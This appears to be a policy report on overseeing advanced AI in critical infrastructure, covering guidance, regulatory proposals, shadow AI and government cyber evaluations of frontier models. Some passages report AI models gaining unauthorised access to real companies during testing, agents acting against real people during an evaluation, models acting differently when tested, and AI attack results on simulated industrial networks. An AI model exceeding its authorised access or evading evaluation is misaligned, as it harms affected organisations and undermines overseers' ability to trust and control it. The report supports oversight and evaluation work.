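# Institutional designs for overseeing advanced AI in critical infrastructure

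## Critical infrastructure, advanced AI and the parts of an oversight arrangement

Critical infrastructure means the services whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Statutes define it more exactly, but their definitions differ. The organisations that run these services have used statistical models and machine learning for years. More recently, they have started to buy systems built on general-purpose AI models, which outside companies train and the buyers cannot fully inspect. Overseeing these systems means deciding who tests them, who is told when they fail, who may order them shut down, and how to keep the service running without them.

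The developer is the company that trains a model. The operator is the organisation that runs the service and uses the AI system in it. Engineers also call the person at the controls an "operator", but "control-room staff" is less confusing.

### The basic terms

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controller that opens a sluice gate. It is distinct from office computing, such as a payroll server. A corrupted spreadsheet wastes time and money, but an error in operational technology can have direct physical effects. A wrong command to a circuit breaker, for example, can black out a town or send current down a line that a repair crew is working on.

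Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly. For example, if an automatic shutdown fails to close a gas valve when the pressure climbs too high, people may die. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" only in this narrow physical sense. Security, by contrast, concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

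A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many are large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and often images, and answer requests made in ordinary language. *SoK*, an August 2026 survey of security research from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, uses the looser term "frontier AI" for large general-purpose systems as a class (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, these systems, unlike narrow AI, adapt to context, reason across different kinds of information, use outside tools and support work that runs partly or wholly without people. For example, a narrow model might only forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, while a frontier model can summarise an incident report and then draft a repair schedule without being retrained in between.

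That flexibility makes testing harder, since no list of the model's uses is complete. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and its partners point out, so the same question may get two different answers.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text or predictions. A model that drafts a plan for an engineer to read is an assistant, but the same model becomes an agent once the operator gives it credentials for the control system. This requires only a change in permissions, which an operator can make without buying anything new.

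### Where operators use AI now

Engineers often map an industrial organisation with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI is already used or might be used.

| Level | What sits there | Established or possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators and other equipment in contact with the physical process | Readings that serve as training data for predictive models |
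| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units that regulate a process automatically | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and control software for a single process or line | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that monitor a whole site or region, including archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, and recommendations that support staff decisions |
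| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and enterprise computing | Language models and agents for office workflows, and analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the control network. Accounts from the electricity industry in autumn 2026 broadly fit this pattern. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). At PJM, a large US grid operator, a tool from Google's Tapestry project helps staff review applications to connect new power plants to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists many other possible uses, from outage planning to transformer health, but adds,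 "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

Language models are nevertheless moving closer to grid operations. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot in which California's grid operator uses them to manage and coordinate planned maintenance outages. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the vendor met more than 200 of the operator's staff and then trained the underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The vendor stresses that the tool makes no predictions and only streamlines the work. This role is modest, but it bears directly on which lines are in service on a given day.

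Researchers have gone further, building prototypes that use language models to help run or analyse power grids. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, which combines language models with grid simulations to give recommendations to control-room staff. The bibliography of *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) lists several more prototypes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes which additional lines to disconnect after a utility has shut some down to prevent wildfires. The project trained a general-purpose model to imitate the answers of a conventional optimisation program, on the grounds that general models lack knowledge of grid physics, operating constraints and safety requirements. Newer models may have more knowledge of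 physics, but someone must still supply the current state of a particular company's network.

Regulators have only begun to ask how far this has gone. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The companies must file twice a year and state whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI, with the first filings due in 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Such an inventory is a minimal requirement, and operators may struggle to provide much more. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. No survey supports this one person's judgement, but an investigator would need exactly that record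 after an accident.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries published the guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The American agencies are CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The others are the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical tools and rule-based automation.

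The document has four principles. First, operators should understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it. Second, they should consider whether a given use in operational technology is justified or whether an established tool would do. Third, they should set up governance and assurance, which covers accountability and testing. Fourth, they should embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI system and the service can continue if that system fails. The principles are voluntary and do not override existing law.

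The agencies are unusually firm that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT) environments. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer on which staff may then act.

How much the warning rules out depends on what counts as making a decision. The same agencies accept AI that gives recommendations to staff at level 3 of the Purdue model, and they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The warning plainly rules out a language model that trips a breaker by itself, but it appears to allow one that advises a tired engineer to trip it, because a person decides. CISA and its partners also warn that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-related information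 when the AI does. If the engineer has no time to check the advice, the human decision is a formality, and it is hard to see why the risk would be smaller than if the model acted alone.

### Failures inside a service and attacks from outside

Oversight has to address two dangers that need different remedies. An AI system can fail inside a service that depends on it, and someone can use AI to attack a service, whether or not that service uses AI itself. The operator has most of the control over failures inside the service, because it chooses the product, the permissions and the amount of checking. But a water company that has never bought an AI product can't use its purchasing rules to prevent AI-enabled attacks. It depends on its defences and on what developers and governments do about dangerous capabilities before a model is widely available.

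The two dangers overlap when an attacker targets the operator's own AI. Thapa and colleagues distinguish attackers who use AI to do more, attackers who compromise an AI system already in use, and attackers who tamper with a system's data or components before anyone installs it. For the first group, they find the evidence strongest for attacks in which AI assists people or automates some of the stages, and weaker for AI that compromises infrastructure entirely by itself. However, their literature search ended in January 2026, and models have become considerably more capable since then.

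The CSIRO paper's main contribution is a set of five risk dimensions, which describe how risks arise and spread rather than naming types of attack. Capability emergence covers the new means of attack and defence that AI creates. With AI, attackers need less expertise and time. Defenders also gain, but more slowly, because their tools must meet strict requirements on timing, false alarms and human approval. Infiltration pathways are the routes by which systems can be compromised, such as training data, model updates, the document collections that an assistant searches, and the chatbots that employees use without permission, which the paper calls "shadow AI".

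Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others through shared models, shared data or physical connections. Control authority concerns who actually determines the outcome under pressure. Staff may have the formal right to overrule a system but be unable to exercise it because the system's recommendation is opaque or events move too fast. Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover. The paper cites shortages of expertise, immature tools and unclear responsibilities as problems in this area.

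The research behind these dimensions is uneven. Of the 226 records that Thapa and colleagues retained, 157 bear on capability emergence and only 23 on cross-system propagation, with some records counted under several headings. They treat these numbers as a measure of what the public literature covers, not of how often incidents happen, and acknowledge that AI-driven cascades between sectors are hard to observe or validate. This is a problem for anyone designing public oversight, because the evidence is thinnest on failures that affect an operator's neighbours. An operator has good commercial reasons to prevent failures that it will pay for itself, but weaker reasons to prevent those that fall on others.

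### An invented example: the transmission company

A scenario in the CSIRO paper, adapted here with invented details and figures, shows how the dimensions connect. A transmission company runs the high-voltage lines that carry electricity from power stations to local networks. It buys an assistant from a vendor, which built the product on a developer's frontier model. During an incident, the assistant triages alarms by grouping related ones and ranking them by urgency. It also recommends switching actions, meaning which circuit breakers to open or close to reroute power. It bases its output on passages retrieved from engineering manuals, old incident tickets, notes on the layout of the grid, vendor advisories and internal procedures. The assistant cannot operate a breaker, so a member of the control-room staff reads the recommendation and decides what to do.

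Mistakes in switching power lines leave little time for correction, because current shifts almost instantly to the lines still in service. Suppose 1,200 megawatts flow through four identical parallel lines, each able to carry 550. With all four in service, staff can safely disconnect one, since the other three then carry 400 megawatts each. If one line is already out for repair, disconnecting another leaves two lines carrying 600 megawatts each, which is above their limit.

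One evening a storm sets off a flood of alarms. (NLR puts such a flood at 1,000 alarms an hour, or about one every four seconds.) The assistant retrieves a layout note that shows all four lines in service, although one has been out since the previous week. It recommends opening a line to isolate a suspected fault. In the original scenario an attacker has tampered with the assistant's sources or with a model update, but a note that nobody had updated would be enough to produce the same recommendation on the screen.

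The advice cites the correct procedure, and earlier advice has been sound, so the engineer accepts it. The two remaining lines overload. Protective equipment disconnects one of them, the last line cannot carry 1,200 megawatts alone, and the flow shifts onto a neighbouring company's network. The assistant's summary of the incident enters the ticket system with the wrong layout. The maintenance planners use that summary, and so does the assistant the next time it searches for guidance. If the fault lies in a model update rather than a local note, other companies with the same product may receive equally bad advice on the same night. That would be a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail for a shared reason. Recovery is slow because the company kept no record of which passages the assistant had retrieved, and its contract does not specify whether the operator or the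 vendor must investigate.

A separate calculation using live measurements would expose this error before anyone touched a breaker, provided that the calculation does not rely on the same faulty note and that staff do not skip it to save time. Keeping a person in the loop is no substitute for that check, because this error occurred with a person in the loop throughout.

Six parts of an oversight arrangement would bear on this company, roughly in the following order.

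1. Independent evaluation: before the company buys the assistant, a body that neither built the underlying model nor profits from its release tests what the model can do, including whether it could help someone attack a grid.
2. Deployment testing: the company tries out the complete assistant with its own documents, alarms and control-room staff before anyone relies on it in an incident.
3. Checkpoints: when the developer replaces the model, or the company wants to let the assistant operate breakers itself, use may not continue until the responsible parties have met stated conditions.
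4. Incident reporting: the company informs an outside body of failures and of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an unsafe recommendation that an engineer caught in time.
5. Temporary use limits: an authority withdraws or narrows permission to use the assistant for a fixed period while investigators look for the cause.
6. Fallback systems: people, equipment and procedures that the company has tested in advance keep the power flowing while the assistant is unavailable or untrusted.

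## The proposed arrangements and the AI uses they would cover

Two American proposals from late 2026 combine several of these parts. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) responds mainly to AI models that escaped their developers' control during tests. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) responds to services adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

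### The AI Assurance Compact

Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, of the McCrary Institute at Auburn University, published their proposal on 23 September 2026. President Trump had called for an "AI czar" and an "AI Force" but gave few details of either. The week before, Google had disclosed that its Gemini model gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made similar disclosures. Cilluffo and Sellers conclude that powerful AI systems can take consequential actions that their developers did not anticipate. They argue that an agent with authority to change equipment settings at a utility could fail, exceed that authority or be influenced by an attacker. In the worst case, the operator would lose both power and the ability to restore it.

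The proposed AI Assurance Compact would be between the makers of AI models, the government, and the owners and operators of the country's most critical digital systems. It is based on capability, control and continuity. Capability means the United States keeps its lead in AI, and control means constant testing with clear accountability. Continuity means essential services can keep running, and recover, when their AI fails, when an attacker compromises it or when staff have to disconnect it.

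Developers would have to give independent evaluators continuing access, roughly equal to that of employees, to examine training, internal use of models, and deployment. The evaluators would have protected channels to report problems and could publish safety findings, subject to narrow confidentiality rules. A high-consequence system would have to pass independent review before release and be scrutinized again after any material change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, could set common criteria with the agencies responsible for each sector.

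These requirements would depend on risk, so they would not exempt foreign models or models with open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download and run). Enforcing them would be difficult. For example, an American authority cannot place evaluators inside a laboratory in Beijing, though it could forbid American operators to use that laboratory's models.

The compact's checkpoints would apply when a model's capabilities materially exceed the safeguards its developer has demonstrated. Before a high-consequence activity, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. Uncertainty would not automatically count as permission. If nobody could adequately control the risk, designated authorities could require limits or a temporary suspension until independently reviewed evidence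 supported proceeding. Companies would also have to report serious incidents rapidly to the government and affected organisations, and preserve the evidence. Providers would warn one another about attackers they had banned, so that those attackers could not simply switch providers.

Operators would need evidence specific to the task and operating environment before deploying AI in an essential service. The hypothetical transmission company therefore couldn't rely on the developer's general test results and would have to do deployment testing of the assistant. But the compact has no obvious place for the vendor, which built the assistant on another company's model and doesn't operate the grid.

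Cilluffo and Sellers want most of these duties to be binding, although the word "compact" suggests a voluntary agreement. They credit the leading American developers with transparency and, in some cases, voluntary pauses, but argue that the country cannot rely on such restraint. They leave open whether an AI czar, an AI Force, existing agencies or some combination would enforce the duties, and consider this less important than the mission. That seems too relaxed, because the power to suspend a company's product normally comes from a statute, which has to specify who holds it.

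### The Carnegie resilience agenda

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, published *Load-Bearing* on 3 December 2026, after a year of research. Its three authors had examined the risks of concentrating essential information and systems in a handful of cloud companies in January 2024, and they think several large outages since then have confirmed those risks. AI adds another layer of concentration. It also creates mutual dependence between AI and infrastructure, because power companies use AI, and AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

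Pendleton and colleagues worry mainly that choices about AI will become hard to reverse. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern with AI today, with more at stake. A failed model at a bank may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water. People will also have fewer opportunities to step in as AI gradually displaces human labour. Pendleton and colleagues therefore want resilience measures in place now, while private investment in AI is large enough to cover the cost and before repairs become too expensive.

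The agenda is addressed to far more parties than the compact is. Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to all branches of federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and draw them from established practice in managing new technology. The recommendations bind nobody until they are adopted by a legislature or regulator or written into a contract, but an operator can act on good advice without waiting for Congress. A drawback of the argument from timing is that the transmission company would have to pay for safeguards before it knew whether the assistant was worth keeping.

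### How firmly the duties would bind

Several other proposals concentrate on developers. They differ most in what happens when an evaluation is late or its result is bad.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments on a framework whose main requirement is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. It relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, to give the other obligations force.

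The compact has the opposite default. An understaffed agency lets untested models through under the deadline rule, but under the compact it would hold up models that may be safe, including some that could help a utility find weaknesses in its own defences. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the US think tank Third Way, proposes making every decision to block or release a model time-bound and reversible. That would limit the damage from a wrongly blocked model but help less with a wrongly released one, because nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

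The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license outside experts, called Independent Verification Organizations, to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) likens these organizations to the auditors of public companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing private assessors in general, suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

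The compact would make some of the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners mandatory for operators. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance also asks operators to update their incident response plans for new uses of AI.

| Proposal | Who would act | Main measures | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Compact (Cilluffo and Sellers) | Developers, operators and government | Embedded evaluation, checkpoints, incident reporting, evidence from the service itself | Authorities could require limits or suspension |
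| *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton and colleagues) | Governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies | Resilience measures during adoption | Recommendations |
| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Developers and CAISI | Evaluation before release | Mandatory, but CAISI could not block release |
| *Check Before Launch* (Third Way) | Developers releasing frontier models in the US | Evaluation before and after release; first access for trusted infrastructure defenders | Mandatory, with reversible decisions |
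| FRONTIER Act (Fortune) | Developers and licensed verifiers | Outside evaluation of safety frameworks | Law, if Congress passes it |

### How a rule decides which AI it covers

Any binding rule must specify which AI uses it covers, because a transmission company also uses AI for tasks like filtering spam. Legislators can define coverage by sector, function, degree of control over decisions, or model capability. The hypothetical assistant is a difficult case because it cannot operate a breaker, but following its advice overloaded two power lines.

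#### Sector

A sector rule is the easiest to apply. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes one such rule, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covers 11 sectors and applies whatever technology an operator uses. Operators must register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme that extends to their supply chains. Under such a law, the transmission company has duties whether its assistant recommends actions or takes them.

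The weakness of a general duty to manage risk is its lack of detail. It applies equally to the control-room assistant and to a chatbot that answers billing questions, and it does not specify how the company should test either. A rule for electricity companies also has little direct effect on the developer, which may not know that its model is advising a control room.

#### Function

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to risk, classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

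The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading. It describes systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

It is unclear whether the assistant meets this definition. Isolating a fault protects equipment and repair crews, and bad advice can endanger both, which suggests that the assistant is covered. But the vendor could say that it intended only a productivity tool, and the preamble's examples are monitors and alarms, not advisers. The Act also exempts a listed use that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because the system performs only a preparatory task. Grouping alarms might qualify, but a recommendation to open a particular breaker is harder to call preparatory when the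 engineer acts on it within a minute. The vendor makes the first assessment and has an obvious interest in finding that the stricter rules don't apply.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July). For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027.

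Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, written for the US research organisation MITRE, also starts from function. If Congress decides to regulate, Sledjeski would set priorities according to the risks that AI introduces to "national critical functions", and would involve the federal agencies responsible for each sector. This approach would depend less on how a vendor describes its product, because a function such as keeping a transmission grid stable is plainly critical whatever the product is called.

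#### Degree of control

Montana's law covers AI uses according to how much the AI decides. Its main purpose is to restrict the state government, which is unusual for a law that contains an infrastructure rule. Officials may limit the private use of computing only for a compelling public interest, and one such interest is ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by an AI system develops a risk management policy.

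Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines a system as "critical artificial intelligence" if its purpose is to make a consequential decision or it is a substantial factor in making one. Going by this definition alone, the assistant might qualify, because the engineer opened the line on its recommendation.

The definition excludes systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve completed human work, carry out preparatory tasks or detect patterns in decisions, in wording very close to the EU's exemptions. It also excludes cybersecurity tools, spreadsheets and search engines. A further exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations or answer questions, if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content.

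That last exclusion almost certainly removes the assistant. Vendors of language-model products routinely have such a policy, but a ban on unlawful content would not stop the assistant from passing an outdated layout note to the control room. If the company later let the assistant open breakers, the assistant would do more than communicate, and the exclusion would presumably no longer apply. A court might still have to decide whether opening a breaker is a "consequential decision", which is not in the Act's list of definitions. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same phrase for decisions about a person's job, loan or housing, a meaning that would not cover opening a circuit breaker.

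Montana's legislators may have wanted to exempt ordinary chatbots, which is reasonable. But the exclusion applies equally to a recommendation that someone has time to check and one that arrives during a storm. A better test would depend on whether staff have the time and independent information to reject the advice.

#### Model capability

A capability rule applies to the model itself, usually before anyone buys it. Third Way's proposal, for example, would cover every laboratory seeking to release a frontier model in the United States, and would define "frontier" by training volume and capability. Training volume is simple to measure, but any fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

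In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Harness Gap* (Mussington, 2026) recounts that the release led Vice President JD Vance to convene a call with the heads of five technology companies. Third Way proposes giving trusted infrastructure defenders access to such models first. This rule is best suited to attacks from outside, and it would help even a water company that uses no AI, because its suppliers would have time to repair their software.

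The transmission company would gain less. The developer's evaluators would finish their work before the vendor connected the model to any engineering manuals. If the vendor then switched to a small model below the threshold to save money, the rule would not apply, although the advice might get worse. Mussington objects more generally that vetting individual frontier models targets the wrong point. The "harness" of the title is the software that connects a model to tools and information. The invented incident supports the objection, because the outdated note reached the engineer through the harness and no test of the model alone would have found it.

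A legislature could combine these boundaries by applying a capability rule to developers and a function rule to operators. The function rule would cover AI systems that give advice as well as those that act. But any rule for operators depends on companies knowing which AI systems they have.

### Why operators may not know what AI they use

Infrastructure operators often do not know what AI is in use in their organisations, because employees use tools that nobody has approved. For a study of this "shadow AI" published in June 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO interviewed 32 people in senior roles at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Participants at 26 of them described unapproved use as common. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

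One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used such tools, and another admitted to preparing a technical report with one. Some administrators with elevated permissions also used them. Remote working makes this use harder to detect because people can use their own devices. Participants said that unsanctioned use continued after their organisations introduced official tools.

These are managers' impressions rather than measurements. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and did not seek a statistically representative sample, so "26 of 27" is not an industry-wide rate. They found no unsanctioned AI agents, no safety-critical use and no major incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because executives are badly placed to know what control-room engineers type into their phones, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their method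 may under-represent frontline practice.

AI also arrives inside software the operator already owns. The CSIRO team calls this "unassessed capability expansion", in which embedded AI features introduce risks nobody has examined. Suppose a routine update adds a language model to the transmission company's mapping software to summarise layout notes. The company would then have two AI systems influencing its switching decisions but would have approved only one.

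New York's audit is meant to get this information from the companies. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses. Rory Christian, who chairs the state's Public Service Commission, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools carry risks, according to The News International. Those risks include breaches of privacy and fabricated output. Dennis DiBari, of the Department of Public Service, described the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago.

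National Grid, one of the state's major utilities, said it would supply the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data. Connecticut may follow New York. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned the state's utility regulator in October 2026 for a review of AI use, according to *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (Roman, 2026).

New York's utilities must state the type of model each system uses, which is enough to distinguish the transmission company's assistant from a demand-forecasting system. But to anticipate a common-cause failure, the commission would also need to know whether several utilities rely on the same developer's model, and it can't learn that from a form that lists only "generative AI". The filings are also limited by what managers know. At most of the Australian organisations, management knew that some tools were in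 use but could not list them, so an inventory would have been incomplete. Still, having to file twice a year gives managers a reason to look for such tools.

### Designating the AI industry itself

A separate proposal would make the AI industry a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 that the US government already recognises. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies four criteria that CISA has proposed: the assets must form a coherent sector, their disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must fail to manage the risk, and designation must bring a real benefit. ARI would include model developers, data centres, specialised chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI services. It argues mainly that a handful of companies build the models on which other sectors depend, so a vulnerability in one model can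 spread widely. It wants the President to designate the sector and Congress to let the executive set security baselines. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, one of the Carnegie authors, makes a related case for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems behind AI. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that designation would also bring practical help, often free, such as incident response services and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to gain this status one day, but that an existing sector such as information technology might cover them. He noted that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests, and predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. Designation would mainly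 protect AI companies. It might keep the transmission company's assistant online during an attack, but it would not by itself improve the assistant's advice.

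## Independent evaluation of frontier models

A rule that depends on a model's capability needs someone to measure that capability. Developers test their own models, but they also earn money by releasing them. Independent evaluators include government bodies and private organizations, and both need the developer's cooperation to test anything beyond the public product.

### Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

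Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and builds its harder tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. It publishes results for named models and explains the limits of its tests, so an infrastructure operator can judge how far a result applies to its network. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most of the work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

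The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which already has agreements with developers to test some models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before release.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) expects CAISI to have more trouble hiring than covering the cost of computing, because AI companies pay more. Most people with the right experience have worked for an AI developer, and Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal includes no recusal rules or cooling-off periods to address the resulting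 conflicts of interest.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

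A coalition from the political left and right wants the Trump administration's AI testing framework published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, who mostly have not. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would hurt AISI, which depends on developers for early access. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

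Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them, but that reason does not apply to the list of covered models. A utility about to buy a product built on a frontier model has a legitimate interest in knowing whether the government tested the model and what it found.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in the same month as the order, and Conner calls the overall result a de facto licensing system.

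### How an evaluation proceeds

Evaluators first need access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers, as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights. To test the worst case, evaluators also need a version without safeguards, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model that way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests without safeguards, and the institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models behave with safeguards on.

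Next, the evaluators choose their tests. AISI has about 95 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill in a self-contained setting, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. It also has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

To compare models over time, AISI converts their results on the narrow tasks into a time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year.

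Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer measure improvement in its successors. Evaluators therefore need steady funding to keep adding harder tests.

Evaluators must also try hard to bring out the model's full ability. One important setting is how many tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, it can use. AISI limits each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million, and expects that performance would still improve with more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85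 at list prices. A determined attacker could easily afford a longer run. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

Someone then has to judge what the scores mean, often by comparing them with a capability threshold. Labels such as "hard" can mislead, because tasks that are difficult for people may not be difficult for AI. Irregular, a private evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model succeeded on 30% of medium challenges but 39% of hard ones, and solved none in the top category.

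Finally, the evaluators write a report, which may or may not have consequences. AISI uses its results to inform governments, and the National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice to businesses. A law could go further and require developers to delay a release or add new safeguards after a bad result.

### Results on simulated industrial networks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, which simulates an industrial control system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its skill with operational technology. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in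 3 of 10 attempts.

The consultancy Booz Allen ran its own tests in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the edge of the network to the industrial control network.

| Test | Model | Date reported | Result |
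|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Average of 16 steps (50%) |
| "The Last Ones" | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps (69%) |
| "The Last Ones" | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "The Last Ones" | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts in an early report, 3 of 10 in a later one |
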